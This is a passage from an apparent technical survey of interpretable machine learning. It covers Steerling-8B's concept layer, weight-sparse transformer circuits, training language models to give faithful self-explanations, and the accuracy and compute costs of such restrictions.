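| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the logit from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concepts and their names, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

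A low detection error is easy to achieve because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. If ten of the 33,732 were present, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0027. Guide Labs also reported a more informative detection score of 96.2%, where chance is 50%.

A concept can also carry information that isn't in its name. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its activation might be 0.95 in texts about men's matches and 0.90 in texts about women's. The arithmetic would still be right, and switching the concept off would have the predicted effect, but a reader would not learn that gender had affected the output. This resembles the encoding problem with masks.

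Feeding in the correct labels during training is meant to prevent hidden messages, since a label is either 0 or 1 and can't carry extra information. The developers phased the labels out after pretraining because the finished model has to use its own predictions. None of the four metrics would detect the hidden message about gender. The overlap metric compares known concepts with unknown ones, and the name-matching metric relies on another language model's rating of the tokens that a concept's direction makes more likely. A direct test would check whether a classifier could predict gender from the activation alone in passages about sports.

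The developers also showed nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 sampled concepts, without the names. The annotators judged the words to form a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fit the words, and human-written names scored 3.50. These results support the names as summaries of the labelled text, but they don't show that the model's internal variables encode the same ideas.

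Steering experiments test the variables directly. The developers added a concept's direction to the model's hidden states and had another language model rate how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Across 72 random concepts, the average rose from 0.03 without steering to 1.07 with it. But roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The developers attributed this to the absence of steering in training, which means the intervention failed the validity condition. After some training on steered states, the average reached 1.25. Concept directions can therefore influence the text, but these experiments don't show which concepts are responsible for text produced without steering.

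*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough* (2026) used Steerling-8B's concept scores to study overconfidence. When example prompts made the model more overconfident, the concepts whose contributions changed most were about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. The finding is unexpected and potentially useful, but it depends on the scores being correct, which the experiment didn't test.

### Restricting the weights

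An accurate concept score doesn't show how the model's 32 layers classified a passage as being about football. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make these calculations readable by removing most of a model's connections. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread one idea over many neurons.

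They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. Give each node (a neuron or a similarly small component) a switch.
2. Where a switch is off, freeze the node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on, until the circuit is as small as possible at a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

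This is close to the search for a sparsest erasure mask, except that it erases internal nodes instead of input features and replaces their values with an average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. They also passed both halves of the erasure test, since freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while freezing only the circuit severely damaged that performance.

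The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that indicates a quotation mark of either type and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The model also uses some of these nodes for other purposes in Python code, so the description is complete only for this task.

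Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether a list is nested inside another and so needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, because a long list would dilute the average. The full model did fail this way, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than the erasure test, because the search for the circuit didn't optimise for such predictions. But the team chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

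A circuit shows the calculation for every string in the task, while an input attribution marks the parts of one string that affected the answer. An attribution might mark only the opening quotation mark, for example, without showing how the model used it. Either can be small when the other is large. The bracket circuit has only seven nodes, but it averages over the whole text, so every token has some effect on its answer and an accurate attribution might have to include them all. A dense network might depend on one word but process it through thousands of neurons.

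Restricting the weights also doesn't settle what values should replace the nodes removed in a test. The model was never trained with most of its nodes frozen at their averages, so freezing a node may disturb the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones in weight-sparse models, but not in dense models.

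Sparse models need far more computing power than dense ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Such edits test whether the two models work alike more directly than the matching outputs reported for DiET's copies do.

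### Rewarding written explanations

A language model can also explain its answers in words, and developers can train it to do so more faithfully. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns a test of such explanations into a reward. Suppose a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The experimenters insert "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model then answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the word changed the answer, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. The explanation should leave the word out if the answer stays the same.

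Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward for an explanation is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, so always mentioning it or never mentioning it gives an average reward of only 0.5.

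Cheah and colleagues trained two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. One version of the experiment inserted random words, and the other inserted hints, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer. Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether an explanation mentioned the insertion and whether the insertion influenced the answer. With random words, training raised the correlation to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If half of the explanations mention the insertion, mention and influence match in about 77% of cases for Llama and 70% for Qwen. For hints, the paper reports correlations of 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same figures for a different kind of training, so one pair may be a mistake.

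The other kind of training taught the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose to 0.537 and 0.552. Although the models had become better at detecting an insertion's influence, they still left the influential words out of their explanations.

Rewarded models disclosed more, including on new sets of questions, but this hardly carried over from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama reached 0.178 on hints after training on random words, but training on hints didn't help it with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. This avoids false mentions but may leave out context that a reader needs.

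Training rewards the model for how it explains its decision, not for the decision itself. Before training began, the experimenters used the original model to record whether each insertion changed the answer, and they applied the training loss only to the explanation's text. The model gets no reward for using fewer clues, ignoring the hint or reasoning in a way that people can follow. It could base its answer on many tangled associations and still earn the full reward by mentioning one word.

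Unlike DiET, this approach could in principle describe a model without changing how it decides. But the explanation and the decision come from the same weights, so training on one can change the other. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure this effect, and they warn that part of the improvement may come from decisions changing to match the old records.

The test also checks only one inserted factor, not the other reasons in each explanation. The detector looks for forms of the inserted word, so it may miss a paraphrase. It would presumably also count an explanation that mentions "secretly" only to say that the word made no difference.

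*Self-CTRL* (2026) scores the whole explanation by how well an outside person or program can use it to predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a model's explanation is that it refuses requests only when they contain the word "bomb", and this is true, the explanation scores well even though the policy is poor. Two models that behave alike on the tested inputs would get the same score for the same explanation, even if they reached their answers in different ways.

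## How much accuracy the restriction costs

Requiring a model to have checkable explanations rules out some of the models a developer could otherwise train, and one of those might have been the most accurate. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the available models, $\mathcal{F}_v$ the ones that meet the requirement, and $L(f)$ the average error of a model $f$ on real data. Every model in $\mathcal{F}_v$ also belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, so

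$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_v} L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f).$$

The best restricted model therefore can't be more accurate than the best unrestricted one. But there may be many best models, and if one of them meets the requirement, the restriction loses no accuracy. Models A and B from the earlier toy case were both right on every real input, so excluding B and keeping A didn't reduce accuracy.

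The restriction also leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged whenever erasing features produces inputs that never occur in real data, provided the model can tell which features are missing. In principle, a developer could take any model with the lowest average error and change only its answers on those inputs, so that it gives the probabilities that the visible features justify. Its average error would stay the same, because the average covers only real inputs. Text with a mask token nearly meets these conditions, since ordinary reviews never contain one.

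Limiting the size of explanations is more demanding. Suppose the label is the product of 20 features, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Knowing any 19 of them doesn't help predict the label. A model can only guess if it may show at most ten features, must keep its answer when the rest are erased, and may not use encoding. An honest model that shows all 20 features is always right, but its explanations are as long as the input.

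### When a blank patch is evidence

Accuracy and erasure conflict when the fill also occurs in real data and helps predict the label. Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machine leaves a black strip along the edge of each image, and doctors use the machine mostly for very ill patients. Half of the patients have pneumonia. The strip appears on 90% of pneumonia X-rays and 10% of healthy ones. A sign in the lungs appears in 80% of pneumonia cases and 20% of healthy ones, and is independent of the strip given the diagnosis.

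If black is also the fill, it is supposed to mean "nothing is known here". A model that follows this rule has to ignore a black strip and use only the lungs:

| Lung sign | Strip | Share of X-rays | Chance of pneumonia, best model | Chance of pneumonia, black means unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Black | 37% | 97% | 80% |
| No | Black | 13% | 69% | 20% |
| Yes | None | 13% | 31% | 31% |
| No | None | 37% | 3% | 3% |

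The restricted model is right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the best model. The difference comes from the second row, where the restricted model classifies every patient as healthy although most have pneumonia.

The developer could keep the 90% by accepting wrong masks. Painting a black strip black changes nothing, so the sparsest erasure mask would leave out the strip even though the model relies on it. A better option would be to fill erased pixels with a colour that never appears in X-rays, or to add an input that records which pixels are missing. The model could then tell a real black strip from an erased one, which would remove the conflict.

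The lost accuracy may not be worth having. In a second hospital, where the strip appears on half of each group, the best model from the first hospital is right 50% of the time because its predictions depend only on the strip, while the restricted model is right 65% of the time.

### Limited capacity and limited data

A small model may be unable to treat intact and altered inputs differently, which can reduce its accuracy. Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading, either 1 degree above normal or 1 degree below, and a model has to report it. Erased readings become 0, which never occurs in the data, so a model that could handle them separately would lose no accuracy. But a linear model multiplies the readings by fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. It needs $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ to be right when both readings are visible, $w_1 = 1$ when only the first is, and $w_2 = 1$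 when only the second is. No pair of weights satisfies all three conditions.

If half the training examples are intact and a quarter lack each reading, squared error is smallest when both weights are 0.6. For a true temperature of 1 degree, the model then predicts 1.2 degrees from both readings and 0.6 from one. A slightly more flexible model could average the available readings and always be right. Madsen and colleagues argue that masked fine-tuning works because language models have this kind of spare capacity, with far more parameters than their tasks require.

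Limited training data can favour the restriction. The shortfall of a trained model $\hat f$ has two parts:

$$L(\hat f) - \min_{\mathcal{F}} L = \Big[\min_{\mathcal{F}_v} L - \min_{\mathcal{F}} L\Big] + \Big[L(\hat f) - \min_{\mathcal{F}_v} L\Big].$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by using the smaller class, and it can't be negative. The second is the accuracy lost through imperfect training on limited data. Hiding features may reduce the second bracket by making it harder for the network to memorise its examples, and a restricted network can then do better on new data than an unrestricted one. Hiding features may also increase the second bracket, because the network has more to learn.

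### Many equally accurate models

Rudin's case against the trade-off concerns models that disagree on some real inputs but are about equally accurate. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a small tolerance $\theta$, the set is

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{\mathcal{F}} L + \theta\}.$$

Rudin argues that real data often permit a large Rashomon set, and that a large set often contains at least one interpretable model. A developer who finds that model loses at most $\theta$ in accuracy compared with the best model.

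This argument is plausible but not a proof, because good models aren't independent draws. If they were, and one in 1,000 were interpretable, a developer who drew 5,000 would have about a 0.7% chance of finding no interpretable one. But good models may all be complicated because the task is complicated, as in the example with 20 features, where every accurate model has to use all of them.

The opposing view is that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* rejects this view but says it is why developers train the most capable model they can and try to explain it afterwards. The view is more convincing for images and language than for tables of loan or criminal records. A table entry such as "three past crimes" already means something, whereas a model has to combine many pixels to get a meaningful feature such as a hump. Rudin accepts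 that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, but adds that people who understand a model can find faults in it and in the data, and so make the next version more accurate.

The Rashomon set is more likely to contain a model that meets a restriction on behaviour than one that is a readable formula, because the network can remain complicated inside. One of Madsen and colleagues' side experiments suggests that suitable networks may be fairly common. They trained RoBERTa without masks but used masked texts to choose which version to keep from those produced after each pass through the training data. This often worked, so ordinary training sometimes produces a version that handles masks well. They still recommend masked fine-tuning because it was the only approach that did well in all cases.

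### Three measures of cost

Studies of these methods use different measures. Accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right. Agreement is the share of inputs on which a model gives the same label as the model it replaces. Language-modelling loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct tokens. If two models agree on 99.5% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most half a percentage point. But two models with equal accuracy can still disagree. If each is right on 96% of inputs, they can disagree on up to 8%.

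In the table, a dash means that the main comparison doesn't use that measure.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with an original | Language-modelling loss | Computation or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked fine-tuning | No average loss on 16 datasets | – | – | About twice as many epochs |
| Sufficient subset training, attacked pixels | MNIST +0.15%, CIFAR-10 −1.96%, ImageNet −4.7% | – | – | 6.6 times the training time on CIFAR-10, about 4 times on ImageNet |
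| Sufficient subset training, random values | MNIST +0.36%, IMDB −0.87%, SNLI −0.61% | – | – | About twice the training computation |
| Sufficient subset training, fixed fill | MNIST −1.26%, IMDB −0.89%, SNLI −0.32% | – | – | About twice the training computation |
| Multiplicative smoothing, $\lambda$ below 1/2 | Falls as $\lambda$ falls | – | – | Usually 64 runs per prediction |
| Multiplicative smoothing, $\lambda$ of 1/2 or more | Largely preserved | – | – | Many runs per prediction |
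| DiET | – | 99.5% to 100% | – | Repeated mask searches and retraining |
| Steerling-8B | Within about 10% of peers' benchmark average | – | Small offset, reported as fixed | Concept labels for over a trillion tokens |
| Weight-sparse transformers | – | – | Matched to dense models | Far more computation for the same ability |

### Accuracy of the classifiers

The comparison for masked fine-tuning is one of the fairest, because Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned the same two sizes of RoBERTa with and without masks, five times on each dataset. Masking improved performance on some tasks, probably because it discouraged memorisation. However, the average over 16 datasets excludes the larger RoBERTa's failed runs on two artificial tasks. A lack of capacity should have affected the smaller model first, so the training settings are a more likely cause. Madsen and colleagues used RoBERTa's default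 settings, which weren't designed for artificial tasks, and expect tuning them to help.

Bassan and colleagues compared sufficient subset training with networks that only predict labels. On MNIST, accuracy rose slightly when the fill was random values and fell by 1.26% when it was black. They suggest that a constant fill pushes the network towards out-of-distribution inputs. A black fill may also hurt accuracy because black is the digits' real background, so the fill is evidence, like the black strip. If it covers the left side of an 8, the result looks like a 3, and a network that has to keep answering "8" may become worse at recognising real 3s.

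The text results give this explanation mixed support. The mask token never occurs in ordinary text, while random words do, so the token should reduce accuracy less. On SNLI it did, with a loss of 0.32% compared with 0.61% for random words. On IMDB the two losses were almost the same, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The 4.7% drop in accuracy on ImageNet is the largest of these. Bassan and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid it by giving less weight to the loss terms for faithfulness and size, but the explanations might get worse. Accuracy fell more on harder image datasets, but this doesn't establish that the drop grows with scale. The experiments used a simple feed-forward network for MNIST, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a pre-trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so the task and the network changed together.

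### Smoothing and confidence

Multiplicative smoothing can reduce a classifier's confidence without reducing its accuracy. Suppose two pictures differ in only one patch but have different correct labels. The bound behind the certificates lets each label's smoothed probability differ by at most $\lambda$ between the two pictures. With two labels and $\lambda = 1/8$, the smoothed classifier can give the correct label a probability of 0.5625 on both pictures, but no higher on both. Accuracy, which depends only on the top label, would not fall, but a measure that rewards confidence would fall sharply.

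Real classifiers also lose accuracy. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of each network for each value of $\lambda$, including an unsmoothed baseline with $\lambda = 1$. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, more sharply for ResNet-50 than for the Vision Transformer and RoBERTa.

Xue and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture handles missing patches better. Jin and colleagues, who saw the same pattern, think the likely reason is that these models are trained with random masking. If so, training on masks should help other networks too. Xue and colleagues gave ResNet-50 five epochs of such training, but that evidently wasn't enough to close the gap.

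The milder smoothing that Jin and colleagues studied reduces accuracy much less. At $\lambda = 0.5$, their classifiers kept most of their accuracy. At $\lambda = 0.25$, they lost considerably more, but the strict certificate could cover at most two added patches out of 196 instead of one. Sampling the stability rate doesn't reduce accuracy, because it requires no smoothing.

### Who pays for the computation

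Some restrictions mainly shift computing time from one stage to another. Sufficient subset training makes training slower, but its explanations then take almost no time to produce. On CIFAR-10, training with attacked pixels took 2,682 seconds longer than ordinary training. SIS, one of the search methods, took an average of 195 seconds to explain one picture, so the extra training would save time overall after 14 explanations. Anchors took only 0.8 seconds per picture, so it would take about 3,350 explanations to make up the extra training time. These calculations ignore differences in the quality of the explanations and the time spent tuning the new losses.

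Masked fine-tuning requires a modest amount of extra computation in absolute terms. Training the smaller RoBERTa on the slowest of the 16 datasets took 6 hours and 39 minutes on one graphics processor. The models needed more epochs to reach their best performance, but the total running time didn't change in Madsen and colleagues' experiments. A developer who normally stops training as soon as performance levels off would have to train for longer.

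Smoothing adds computation to every prediction. Xue and colleagues ran each classifier 64 times per input, or 63 extra runs, though 16 runs also gave good results. In the earlier example, Jin and colleagues' sampling method takes 150 runs, but only for explanations that someone wants to certify. Sampling therefore takes less computation than 64-run smoothing if users certify the explanations for fewer than 42% of predictions. With 16-run smoothing, the threshold drops to 10%.

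### Language models and scale

The Steerling-8B paper uses two tests to measure how the concept layer affects performance. The less prominent test is fairer because it gives models with and without the layer the same amount of computation. It covers autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, and diffusion language models. For each of several computing budgets spanning three orders of magnitude, it trains models of different sizes to find the best one. The paper reports a small, fixed performance gap for each kind of model, and no sign that the gap grows with scale.

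The paper also describes the offset as a shift in the exponents for the best use of computation, which measure how quickly the best model size grows with the budget. If the exponent were 0.50 without concepts and 0.51 with them, a budget 1,000 times larger would raise the best size by a factor of 31.6 without concepts and 33.9 with them. The gap between the sizes would keep growing with the budget, even though the shift in the exponent was fixed. The exponents concern how to divide computation between model size and training data, so this growing gap neither implies nor rules out a growing loss in performance.

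The developers also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss, and the prediction was within 0.11 nats. That error is equivalent to a difference of about 10% in the typical probability of the correct token. The prediction is accurate enough for planning a training run, but its error could hide a modest change in how much the concept layer reduces accuracy at eight billion parameters.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This shows that an interpretable model can be competitive. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the restriction's effect on accuracy, because the other models also differed in their data and training methods. Some or all of the gap may come from Steerling-8B having used less training computation.

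The small drop in accuracy is also less surprising given how weak the restriction is. Because of the residual, the concept layer doesn't limit what the model can compute, so the drop has to come from the extra parameters and training losses.

The concept layer's share of the parameters should shrink as models grow. It makes up 4% of Steerling-8B, and the developers expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models. Each concept needs a vector as long as the model's hidden state, so if a larger model needs no more concepts, doubling the model's width doubles the size of the layer. Doubling both width and depth makes the rest of the model about eight times as large, which would reduce the layer's share to about 1%. The method also requires labelling more than a trillion tokens of training data, but this adds no parameters, and later models could reuse the labels.

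Weight-sparse transformers are a harder test because they restrict the calculation itself. Comparing their circuits with those of dense models at equal language-modelling loss is a fair test of interpretability, but it leaves out the extra computation the sparse models need to reach that loss. Because nearly all their weights are zero, hardware designed for dense matrices spends most of its time multiplying by zero.

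Gao and colleagues found that making a model's weights sparser made it more interpretable but less capable, and that larger models achieved a better combination of the two. But they had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a small fraction of Steerling-8B's eight billion parameters.

### Gains in robustness

Some restricted models were more accurate than ordinary ones on altered inputs. The clearest case is DiET's tuned network, which was far more accurate than the original on noisy Hard MNIST images, even though Bhalla and colleagues had tuned it to withstand flat patches of colour, not noise. The Neural Concept Verifier's adversary also helped when a shortcut disappeared, but only if some training pictures already lacked the shortcut.

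Other gains are closer to what the method is designed to produce. For example, RoBERTa handles fully masked text better after masked fine-tuning, and smoothed classifiers are more stable. Xue and colleagues tested whether any form of smoothing would make classifiers as stable by comparing random masks with random pixel noise on a Vision Transformer. They revealed every hidden patch in turn for 250 pictures, and the mask-smoothed version kept its label throughout more often.
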